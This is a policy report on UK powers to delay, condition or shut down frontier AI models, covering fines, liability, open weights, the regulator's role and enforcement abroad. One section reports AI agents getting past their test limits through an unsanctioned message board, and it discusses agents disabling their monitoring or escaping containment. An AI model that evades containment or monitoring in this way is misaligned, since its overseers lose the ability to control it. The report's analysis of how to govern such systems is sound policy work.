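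| Make the developer liable | Harm to a person or business | A civil court, often after years | More likely than not | Appeal to a higher court |

Health and safety inspectors already have similar powers to order fixes and delays. An improvement notice gives a firm time to correct a breach, and an appeal suspends the notice. If an inspector believes an activity risks serious injury, they can serve a prohibition notice to stop it at once. That notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal lifts it. The same combination would work for an AI model. A developer that disputed a flaw would not have to rebuild the model during its appeal, but a separate delay order would stop it from launching the model in that time.

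Conditions would often do less damage than a delay. Officials might let a developer offer a model that is good at hacking to banks and software companies that need to find their own weaknesses, but not to anonymous customers. They could also require the developer to monitor requests or keep certain safeguards on. Developers already make such arrangements voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it sold one model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. A legal condition would prevent a developer from relaxing its safeguards when a competitor did.

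A short delay needs only modest evidence because, if officials are wrong, the developer loses only two weeks of sales of its new model and can keep selling the old one. That loss still matters in a market where rivals launch within days of each other, and a regulator that delayed every model as a precaution might lead developers to launch in Britain last. A limit of 14 days, with a minister answering for any extension, would discourage officials from overusing the power.

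The government can sometimes restrict the use of a model without an order against its developer. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the power over suppliers that ministers proposed in August could extend to banning essential services from buying from risky ones. Such a ban is easier to enforce than an order against the developer because the customers are in Britain and already have a regulator. It would protect a water company from a dangerous model but wouldn't stop a criminal from subscribing to the same model at home.

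### Ministers' fast orders

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister act before all the evidence has been gathered. The minister can "call in" a takeover on reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security. An interim order can then stop the parties from completing the deal or sharing sensitive information while officials investigate. To impose a final order, the minister must be satisfied that a risk more likely than not exists, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. Officials have 30 working days to assess the deal and can take another 45, or longer if the buyer agrees.

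Even this can be slow. Ministers called in the takeover of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory, in May 2022, and took almost six months to order its Dutch-based, Chinese-owned buyer, Nexperia, to sell most of it. For a frontier model, the interim order would be the useful part, because a minister could freeze a launch on the day a test went badly while officials spent the next few weeks finding out whether the fear was justified.

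The Act itself does not allow this, because it applies only when someone gains control of a company or an asset. Ministers could use it if a hostile buyer wanted a British AI developer or the rights to its model, but not against a developer that released a dangerous model of its own.

A company normally has 28 days to ask the High Court to review an order, but judges usually defer to ministers on national security. In 2023, LetterOne, an investment company with links to sanctioned Russians, failed to overturn an order to sell a British broadband business. This deference makes the orders effective but also easy to abuse. A similar power over AI would need written reasons and an expiry date, and a judge should review a shutdown without waiting for the company to complain.

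### The kill switch and the search for something narrower

Peers wanted an emergency power over AI systems used in Britain, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 3 September in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Tim Clement-Jones, who had called the White Paper's approach toothless in 2023, proposed the power as an amendment to the cyber bill. It would have let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres if they threatened national security, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Clement-Jones wanted to be able to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure".

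The case for some such power is strong. An agent breaking into hospital systems overnight may do a lot of damage before a regulator can send a letter. But switching off a data centre is a poor way to stop it, because the centre may house hundreds of organisations and closing it could itself take a hospital offline. The agent may also be running in several places. An order to cancel its passwords, disconnect its network or stop serving the model would usually be more precise, provided the developer had practised doing it.

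The title of Kelly's article also contains the objection that British firms rely too heavily on foreign technology. A British order might cut customers off from a model that runs in America without stopping the model. Those that had built services on it would then need a replacement the same day.

Ministers took a different approach with the AI agent clause, which focuses on investigating incidents. In November, the Commons committee still listed a power to restrict or halt deployment as something Britain lacked.

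The government does have some emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, it can make temporary regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers must also believe that existing laws may not be enough. They did not use the Act even during the Covid pandemic. It might help in a national catastrophe, but it is unsuitable for holding back a model that has failed a test.

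Ministers were also looking at a more limited power. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Byrne's transcript, the first principle Burnham set out on 30 November was that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, but he did not announce a legal power to intervene.

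Burnham gave MPs a reason to hurry when he said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from people recognising or reporting such attacks more often, but a change that large in one month is hard to dismiss.

### Models that never leave the company

All these powers would come too late for some incidents if they applied only when a model is released. The committee also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, and enforceable containment rules. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why, since the model's customers had no part in it. In her September letter from the House of Commons, Onwurah describes how OpenAI's agents got past the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

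An order from a minister wouldn't have stopped those agents, because OpenAI itself didn't know what they were doing, but a standing condition might have. For example, the law could require developers to keep experimental agents off the open internet, allow them to exchange messages only through channels that staff can read, and test regularly that staff can shut them all down. If agents crossed a boundary, the company would have to suspend that work immediately, without waiting for an order, and show officials that it had regained control before resuming.

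This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable when the developer has all the logs. It could also be very expensive, because pausing a large training run leaves costly computers idle. A developer that feared a long pause would be tempted to classify a real escape as a software fault. The trigger should therefore be limited to events such as an agent reaching an outside system or disabling its monitoring, and officials should have a deadline for deciding whether work can restart.

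### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards, and they don't have to install any fix the developer publishes later.

An order can make the developer delete its own copy of a model's weights and take down the download page, but it can't remove every copy held by others. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta had some copies taken down, but others stayed in circulation.

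The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing open-weight models, whose low price and easy availability will probably help them spread worldwide. Prime Minister Burnham's fourth principle also supports such safeguards. He told MPs that developers should concentrate on getting models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a dangerous model's weights.

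The only reliable time to intervene is before a developer publishes a model's weights, because an authority can't reverse a release it wrongly allowed. If it wrongly delays a release for three months, it can lift the order. It would therefore be sensible to require more evidence of safety before a developer publishes a very capable model's weights than before it sells access to the model. The developer could sell access for several months first, giving testers and customers time to find problems while it could still withdraw the model.

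Open weights have benefits, though. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building, and researchers can study a model whose developer would not have given them access. A British rule also wouldn't stop someone from downloading a Chinese model. The stricter test should therefore apply only to models that reach a danger threshold, and the government would still have to help hospitals and other likely victims prepare for foreign releases.

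### What a fine would cost

The table shows the maximum fine under four laws for a developer with worldwide turnover of £40 billion. Each law sets two limits, and the higher one applies.

| Law | Maximum | Percentage exceeds the fixed sum above | Maximum for this developer | Equivalent in days of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% | £180 million turnover | £4 billion | About 37 |
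| National Security and Investment Act | £10 million or 5% | £200 million turnover | £2 billion | About 18 |
| Cyber bill, as introduced | £17 million or 4% | £425 million turnover | £1.6 billion | About 15 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €500 million turnover | £1.2 billion | About 11 |

In every case here, the percentage sets the maximum penalty. The Online Safety Act counts only "qualifying" worldwide revenue, broadly what a company earns from the services the Act regulates. If the developer earned £10 billion from a chatbot covered by the Act and its other £30 billion from selling businesses access to its models, which the Act does not cover, the maximum would be £1 billion. The cyber bill reserves its 4 per cent maximum for more serious breaches and sets a maximum of £10 million or 2 per cent for others, so a lesser breach could cost this developer up to £800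 million. The EU's better-known 7 per cent maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

None of the British maximum penalties applies to releasing a dangerous model as such, so Parliament would first have to give frontier developers a legal duty that they could be penalised for breaching. The committee's proposed duty to prevent harm could serve this purpose if Parliament defined clearly enough what a careful developer has to do.

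Even a large maximum fine may not deter a company that is racing its competitors. If a developer expects a one in four chance of the full £1.6 billion fine, the expected cost is £400 million, less than four days of its turnover. Launching first might be worth more than that. A fine works better against a company that ignores an information request or a delay order, because the breach is easy to prove and the company is much more likely to have to pay.

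SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* covers a debate in which some peers wanted to hold individual managers responsible. The Online Safety Act already allows this in limited cases, including when a senior manager fails to take reasonable steps to prevent an information offence. Holding managers responsible for that kind of failure is fairer than punishing them because a model did something nobody understood.

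### Who pays the victim

Fines go to the state, so someone harmed by an AI system normally has to sue for compensation. The committee considers the rules on liability and redress inadequate, but English law offers several routes. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* summarises work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which found that businesses can be liable for AI harms they never intended. An employer may be liable for how its staff use AI, a doctor or architect for relying on it carelessly, and a manufacturer for a defective product even if it was not at fault.

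These routes often reach the organisation that used the system but not its developer. In the earlier hospital example, where an agent marked blood tests as complete, an injured patient would probably sue the hospital trust. The trust could try to recover the money from the software company, and the company from the American developer, but their contracts might limit how much either could claim. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm.

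Product liability could help, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written when most products were physical objects, and it is unclear whether it applies to software supplied online. The Act covers injury and damage to private property but not a company's lost business. The EU has updated its own rules to count software as a product, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

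Victims of a deliberate crime would have the most difficulty holding a developer liable. If a fraudster uses a poorly protected model to empty somebody's bank account, an English court will usually hesitate to blame the developer for what the fraudster chose to do. Parliament could make developers liable if they ignored a required safeguard that would probably have prevented the crime. The victim would still need evidence of how the model worked, so a court should be able to order the developer to produce its records.

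Compensation also has a practical limit, since no company could pay for a pandemic. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 deals with a similar problem by making a nuclear site's operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to arrange financial cover in advance. Requiring frontier developers to buy insurance might also help with safety, because an insurer would want to inspect their safety tests before agreeing a price. But insurers have little experience from which to price a loss of control, and might refuse to cover it.

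### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. He warned the Commons of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

A draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that predates the speech would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it could neutralise or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could face the same maximum fine as under the Online Safety Act, which is £4 billion for the developer in the table if all its revenue counts, plus up to about £5.5 million for each day it continued. The court would also have to order the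 destruction of the model's weights, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

The draft would also prohibit much current research. Anyone in Britain who intentionally pursued AI research in which AI systems set the methods or direction without a person's advance approval would face the same penalties. Leading developers already give their models a growing share of that work. Google DeepMind would have more to lose than most because it is based in London and research carried out wholly abroad would not be an offence.

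Two of its powers are closer to what the committee has in mind. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that someone had broken or was likely to break the law, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. They could issue an emergency direction without a breach if they reasonably believed that a system's dangerous abilities had reached, or were approaching, a level that threatened national security, and that the direction was necessary.

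The emergency direction is the best part of the draft. It must set out the evidence, and the Home Secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would work. It lasts six months at most, and renewing it requires a fresh review and a statement to Parliament. Parliament could adopt this power without accepting the ban or agreeing on a definition of superintelligence. The ordinary suspension notice, however, has no maximum length. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so a company would have to seek judicial review in the High Court.

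More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill on 11 September. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government had already refused to back a ban. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were open to narrower measures on national security. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Backbenchers' bills compete for a few Fridays a year and rarely succeed without the government's help. This one had not become law by early December.

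## Who should hold the powers

ControlAI's draft bill would let the Home Secretary suspend dangerous AI research. In an earlier briefing, ControlAI wanted the institute to become a regulator and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Other proposals would keep the institute as a scientific body and give enforcement to a separate one, create a new AI authority, or leave the decisions to ministers. The government hasn't chosen between these options, and in September 2026 Narayan told Byrne that it was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond.

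Who holds the powers matters most when a test result is inconvenient. Suppose an American developer plans to launch a model in ten days and is also negotiating with ministers over a £5 billion data centre in South Wales. The institute's testers find that the model's safeguards against biological misuse don't work. Whoever holds the powers has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to delay the launch, and then defend the decision to MPs and possibly a judge.

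The table gives a rough assessment of how each arrangement would cope.

| Who holds the powers | Independence from ministers and growth policy | Developers' trust | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | Good, but only with its own board and budget | Likely to fall, because the testers could punish | Fast once it has lawyers and investigators | Directly to MPs; appeals to a tribunal |
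| A separate regulator, using the institute's findings | Good if the law protects both bodies | Easier to keep | Slower, because one body must persuade another | Both answer to MPs; appeals against the regulator |
| A new AI authority | Depends on the Act that creates it | Uncertain | Years to set up | Depends on the Act |
| Ministers | Poor | Depends on who is in office | Hours | To MPs and the High Court, which tends to defer on security |

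### Turning the institute into a regulator

Under ControlAI's proposal, the people who found the flaw could act on it the same day. But the briefing placed its "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also trying to attract data centres. Burnham has since abolished that department, but the institute's new home has the same conflict of interest. An official there who delayed the launch would get in the way of colleagues working on the government's growth plans.

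The Office for Nuclear Regulation shows how to deal with this. Its inspectors belonged to the Health and Safety Executive until April 2014, when the Energy Act 2013 turned the office into a public corporation with its own board. It can order a nuclear operator to shut down a reactor, and it recovers nearly all its costs from the industry. Ministers made the change partly so that the office could recruit and pay specialists more flexibly, which the institute would also like to do. Its sponsor was the Department for Work and Pensions rather than the energy department, which wanted new power stations built.

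Reactor designers voluntarily ask the nuclear regulator to assess their designs years before anyone applies to build them, because faults are much cheaper to fix before construction. This counts against the idea that companies are never open with a body that has power over them. But nuclear assessments move much more slowly than AI development. The assessment of a Chinese reactor design intended for Essex took five years, from 2017 to 2022, while Anthropic and OpenAI release new models several times a year. Nuclear inspectors can also rely on safety standards that engineers have refined since the 1950s, while the institute is still working out how to measure some of the dangers it would have to regulate.

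Ministers have preferred to keep the relationship with developers cooperative. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister called close collaboration "the best way to proceed". Eight months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without involving the institute.

Another reason for caution would apply even if developers didn't mind the institute holding these powers. If the institute cleared a model that later caused serious harm, it would have to investigate its own mistake.

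### Separating investigation from enforcement

Aviation avoids this problem by giving the two jobs to different bodies. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines and pilots, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) finds out why aircraft crash. The AAIB can't ground an airline or fine anyone, but its inspectors have a legal right to enter a crash site and take the flight recorders. It is part of the Department for Transport, but by law it can't take instructions from anyone about how it conducts an investigation. Parliament could therefore protect the institute's findings from political pressure without moving it out of government.

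In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. The AAIB recommended changes to how the Civil Aviation Authority oversaw air displays, which would have been much harder to do if the two had been one organisation. The police later asked the High Court for the AAIB's evidence. The court gave them film from cockpit cameras but refused to release what the pilot had told investigators.

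An AI law could make the same distinction, protecting what engineers tell the institute but sending its test results to the regulator. The protection would still be weaker than in aviation, because the AAIB investigates after an accident, whereas the institute's findings could prevent a developer's launch. The developer would know that a bad result would go to the regulator, whoever ran the test.

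The fullest case for keeping the AI Security Institute out of enforcement is *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and academics from several universities. It proposes that Parliament make the AI institute an independent technical body that reports publicly on whether developers are complying with the law. Existing regulators would enforce the law at first, with a new regulator for frontier AI added later if necessary. The paper compares this role to that of the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on the use of patients' data and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It also warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body on AI, was less effective because it never became independent as planned.

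Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, although it states that contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it. The paper is more cautious about access than about independence. It warns that if Britain demanded too much access, other countries would demand the same and put companies' secrets at risk. The paper was written two years before the White House interrupted the institute's access, and its argument relies on goodwill that has since proved fragile.

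Many people who want a "statutory footing" for the institute mean different things by it. In January 2025 the government promised one to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted one for the central risk team and the regulators too. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament in September 2026 wanted a statutory footing together with licences for advanced AI. An Act could give the institute a board and protect it from closure without giving it the right to see any models.

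With a right of access added, separation is probably the best arrangement for frontier models. Its main weakness is the handover from the institute to the regulator. In the South Wales case, the regulator would have to understand the institute's evidence and decide within days, so it would need some technical staff of its own. The regulator might also do nothing. Aviation partly addresses this risk by giving an organisation that receives an AAIB safety recommendation 90 days to explain what it will do, or why it won't act. For a model about to launch, the limit would have to be more like three days.

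It is also unclear who the regulator would be. Ofcom has investigated large technology companies, but its online safety powers cover particular kinds of internet service. Parliament would have to extend those powers considerably to cover a model still in development.

### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has twice proposed a new body to bring the sector regulators together. During the first attempt, he told the Lords that the government had given itself "all the eyes and not the hands to act", according to IAPP's *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords*.

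His bill would grant fewer powers than that suggests. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which he introduced in November 2023, would create an AI Authority to monitor risks, watch for new developments and look for gaps between regulators, much as the White Paper's central functions already do. The authority would also have to "ensure" that regulators take account of AI and align their approaches, but the bill doesn't say how. It gives the authority no express power to direct a regulator, demand information from one or move a task between them. If the authority asked the Financial Conduct Authority to change its approach, the regulator could reasonably reply that it has to follow its own Act first.

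Ministers would hold most of the power. They could use regulations to create offences and fines, change the authority's functions, or dissolve it after consulting whomever they thought appropriate. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations, which is some protection, but a government with a large majority could close an authority it disliked without passing a new Act.

The bill is also very broad. Ministers would have to require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint an AI officer, with no exemption for, say, a hairdresser that uses a booking chatbot. *UK AI Bill Analysis and Opinion*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this scope and to the bill's uncertain effects on other regulators. Yet the bill contains no specific power to delay the South Wales developer's launch.

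The bill passed the Lords but fell at the 2024 election. Holmes brought it back on 4 March 2025, but Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records no progress after that day. Private members' bills normally lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, and a new session began in 2026.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a much stronger body. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent statutory overseer that would write codes of practice and penalise companies directly. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the overseer could also take systems off the market, and that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them.

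This body could delay the South Wales launch. It would also be the central point of contact for complaints, so the shop worker whose rota software cut her hours wouldn't have to work out which regulator to approach. However, checking hiring software for discrimination requires quite different experts from checking whether a model can help make a pathogen. A single regulator would have to recruit both kinds, and might take many of the second kind from the institute. It would also need a clear boundary with the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), or it would become one more body in a system the committee already finds fragmented.

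### Leaving the decision to ministers

Giving the powers to a minister would allow action within hours and wouldn't require a new organisation. The AI agent clause in the cyber bill already takes this approach, but Smith objects to the very broad discretion it would give the government.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to set the limits on acceptable risk because the government answers to Parliament. But that doesn't mean a minister should decide whether a particular company has crossed those limits. Ministers could set the limits, with Parliament's approval, and leave a regulator to apply them.

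Independence matters most in individual cases. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that Narayan holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department, so one minister could be responsible both for the institute's warning and for keeping the South Wales investor happy. Even if he decided honestly, nobody outside could be sure that he had. A less scrupulous minister could delay a safe model to get a better deal on the data centre.

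Accountability to Parliament is also weaker than it appears. The institute gave evidence to MPs in October alongside senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. But under the government's own rules, civil servants speak to committees on behalf of ministers, so the institute's director isn't free to tell MPs that a minister ignored its advice. Byrne's transcript shows Burnham offering to publish the institute's November letter, but a Prime Minister who disliked the contents could have chosen not to. Parliament didn't get a vote on breaking up the science department, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers had to question ministers afterwards.

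The Tony Blair Institute paper accepts letting ministers impose penalties as a temporary measure, based on the AI Security Institute's evidence and with safeguards against political misuse. A useful safeguard would be to require ministers to publish the AI Security Institute's advice with each decision, leaving out dangerous details, and to explain any departure from it.

A temporary arrangement may be unavoidable. The paper predicted that a new regulator would take several years to set up. The nuclear regulator took about three, from the government's announcement in February 2011 until it became a statutory body, even though it started with experienced inspectors and existing laws. Parliament could now give ministers the power to delay a launch and set an expiry date for that power in the Act, so that a later government couldn't quietly fail to set up the regulator.

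### What powers the central functions need

None of this would help the shop worker much. The ICO and the EHRC each cover part of her problem, and the officials running the central functions can only advise them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 regulators with responsibilities relating to AI, and with so many, a problem like hers can go unaddressed.

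The central risk team would first need the power to require information from regulators. It could then make the ICO and the EHRC disclose how many complaints they have received about rota software, what they have investigated, and whether they employ anyone able to examine the software. At present, both can decline to answer.

The team could then issue a risk notice setting out the harm, the evidence and the laws that seem relevant. Each regulator would have to respond publicly, perhaps within 90 days, as in aviation. A regulator could answer that it had no power over working hours. That answer would be useful because ministers would know which law to change. They should then have a deadline for telling Parliament whether they intend to change it.

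Sometimes two regulators could act on a problem, but each would prefer the other to do it. The centre would then need a power to assign the problem to one of them. The Competition and Markets Authority already has a similar power. It shares competition powers with Ofcom and several other sector regulators, and decides who takes a case if they can't agree. Assigning a problem is harder when no regulator has the power to deal with it. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve regulations extending one regulator's remit, and that regulator would need money for the extra work.

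Regulators have good reasons to be wary of ministers holding these powers. The ICO and the EHRC enforce the law against government departments as well as companies. A minister who could send them notices and new tasks at will could keep them too busy to examine an algorithm that decides who gets benefits. Ministers also spent much of 2026 pressing regulators to support growth. If their letters had legal force, a minister might describe a regulator's caution as a risk to the economy and demand a response.

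Careful drafting could meet most of these concerns. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets ministers give directions to the Health and Safety Executive, but not about how it enforces the law in a particular case. An AI Act could copy that rule, limit risk notices to harm to people, and let regulators withhold anything that would reveal a live investigation. Regulators would have to explain themselves but could still refuse. Assignment is more intrusive, so Parliament should approve it each time a regulator objects. These concerns apply much more strongly to a general power to give regulators orders on AI, which these three powers would make unnecessary.

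Regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not be enough and that they also needed more funding and closer cooperation, Computer Weekly reported. The Tony Blair Institute paper suggests that regulators could share the AI Security Institute's tools and what it learns from developers, which would cost less than building a technical team at each regulator.

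### A market in private assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead put the institute at the centre of their proposed industry of private testers, whom the UK Accreditation Service would certify. The institute would also develop its free testing software, Inspect, into a common standard, making it cheaper for new firms to enter the market.

The economic case is attractive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the assurance industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and cite a government calculation that the right measures could make it worth nearly £20 billion a year. An £11 million government fund supports new assurance technology. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leader in exporting these services.

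It could improve safety too, mainly for organisations that buy AI. A hospital choosing an agent to manage its beds can't test the product properly itself. A certified firm could check whether the agent stops when staff suspend its account, and share the result with other hospitals.

But assurance firms usually get their income from the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Accreditation would help if the accreditor regularly repeated some of the tests and withdrew certificates from lenient firms. The institute would also have its own conflict of interest if ministers judged it by how much work British testers won, because those firms might lose a customer when the institute criticised an American developer.

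Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the role would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. The role wouldn't replace legal powers, because a private tester can't delay a launch, and a developer that dislikes the tester's conclusions can hire another. Holmes's bill would combine the two ideas by requiring businesses that develop or use AI to open their systems to accredited auditors. If Parliament did that for frontier developers, it should let the regulator choose the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

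## Whether UK law can bind developers based abroad

Whoever holds these powers will mostly have to use them against companies in the United States and China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from firms based in those two countries, and it places these firms outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". That is true of what the firms do at home, but the large American ones also do business in Britain, which gives the authorities some power over them.

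Parliament can make laws about what companies do abroad, but it has to say so clearly. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered whether the Serious Fraud Office could demand documents that KBR, an American engineering group, held outside Britain. Investigators were already looking into the group's British subsidiary, and had handed the demand to a KBR executive at a meeting in London. The court still ruled for the American parent, which had no business of its own in Britain, because nothing in the statute showed that Parliament meant the power to cover documents a foreign company held abroad. An AI Act would therefore have to say that it covers foreign developers and the records they keep abroad, though getting them to comply would be harder.

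### Five connections with Britain

| Connection | Powers it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and staff | Delivering legal notices, questioning staff, obtaining documents they can open, seizing assets | Files and decisions that only head office controls |
| Sales to British customers | Testing before sale, conditions, delays, a ban on sale in Britain | Models not on sale in Britain, and sales elsewhere |
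| Public contracts | Any testing or reporting terms the developer will sign | Developers that don't want the contract |
| Use in essential services | Investigating incidents, banning those services from using a product | Use by everybody else |
| Data centres in Britain | Inspecting or switching off the computers there | Work done in another country |

An engineer in a developer's London office can hand over the files they can open, but head office could quickly cut off that access. Prosecuting London staff for a decision made in San Francisco would be unfair, and would give the company a reason to employ fewer people in Britain. Google DeepMind differs because it directs frontier research from London, so Parliament could regulate that research even if the computers were abroad. However, the strictest rules would then apply to the company that had invested most in Britain.

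Britain's strongest power over foreign developers is its control of sales in Britain, which it can enforce without a foreign court's help. If a regulator bans a model from sale, British businesses, app stores and payment firms have to comply even if the developer doesn't. But a developer can comply with a British rule by changing only the British version of its product. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) says that the Act protects people in Britain and doesn't require a platform to change what users elsewhere see. Similarly, an AI developer could add safeguards only for British customers, so a criminal in another country could use the model without them.

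The government could use public contracts to bind developers abroad without a new Act. A department could buy a model on condition that the institute tests every new version and that the developer reports incidents within a day, including those at its own laboratories. An English court could enforce those terms. But a developer will agree only to terms that cost it less than the contract is worth.

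The cyber bill relies on the fourth connection when it lets regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. A data centre in the UK lets officials physically control some computers, which may hold a copy of the model. Shutting them down would cut off British customers, but the developer could keep running the same model from Ireland.

### Training and internal use abroad

None of this lets British officials stop a training run in Texas or inspect the AI agents running on a developer's servers in California, but they might get some influence indirectly. The MHRA inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Britain, and the owners let its inspectors in because they could otherwise lose the British market. Parliament could likewise require a developer, before selling a model in Britain, to explain how it trained the model and used it internally.

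That explanation would come after the training had finished, and a developer that kept a model to itself would never have to give one. Parliament could go further and let a developer sell a frontier model in Britain only if it reported on all its frontier models, wherever it kept them. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to British customers, so it would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face even though its agents were part of a research project.

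Requiring a foreign developer to submit a report is much easier than ordering it to stop work. If the UK government ordered a company to halt a training run in Texas, the company would probably consult its lawyers on American law and continue. The government could then ban the company's products, but that would deprive thousands of businesses of a tool they rely on, and ministers would hesitate to do that over a model nobody in Britain uses.

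Britain has the least influence over a Chinese developer that has no British office and releases its model weights openly. Narayan acknowledged in October that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

### What happened when 4chan refused to pay

Ofcom has already tried to enforce the Online Safety Act against American companies based entirely outside Britain, including the anonymous message board 4chan. According to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*, 4chan is a Delaware company with no British establishment, but Ofcom applies the Act to any service with users in Britain.

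In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that 4chan didn't provide the information and that Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. It also reports that Ofcom added £520,000 in March 2026, mostly because the site had no age checks to keep children away from pornography. When Ofcom asked for the money again in July, 4chan's lawyer replied with another hamster picture, generated with AI (*And finally… spin your wheels*, Scottish Legal News).

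4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. The judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from such suits. He didn't decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but he hinted strongly that it couldn't. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, quotes his remarks in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026). American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties even when no constitutional right is at stake. The second point matters more for AI, because a duty to submit a model for testing might not raise a free speech issue, but a fine for ignoring that duty would still be a penalty.

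4chan's case is typical. Ofcom's head of online safety told a House of Lords committee in a letter dated 6 October that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million (*Online Safety Act*, Griffiths, 2026). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount fined. Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover the money.

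Ofcom also can't block a site just because it hasn't paid a fine. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that a court can order a block only while the company is still breaching its duties. A site that shuts out British users is no longer in breach, so it can ignore the fine. Ofcom has asked for the law to change so that a court could block a site for non-payment alone. It also wants a power to require urgent action from a company without waiting for a court. Anyone drafting an AI Act should consider both changes, because a developer could exploit the same gaps.

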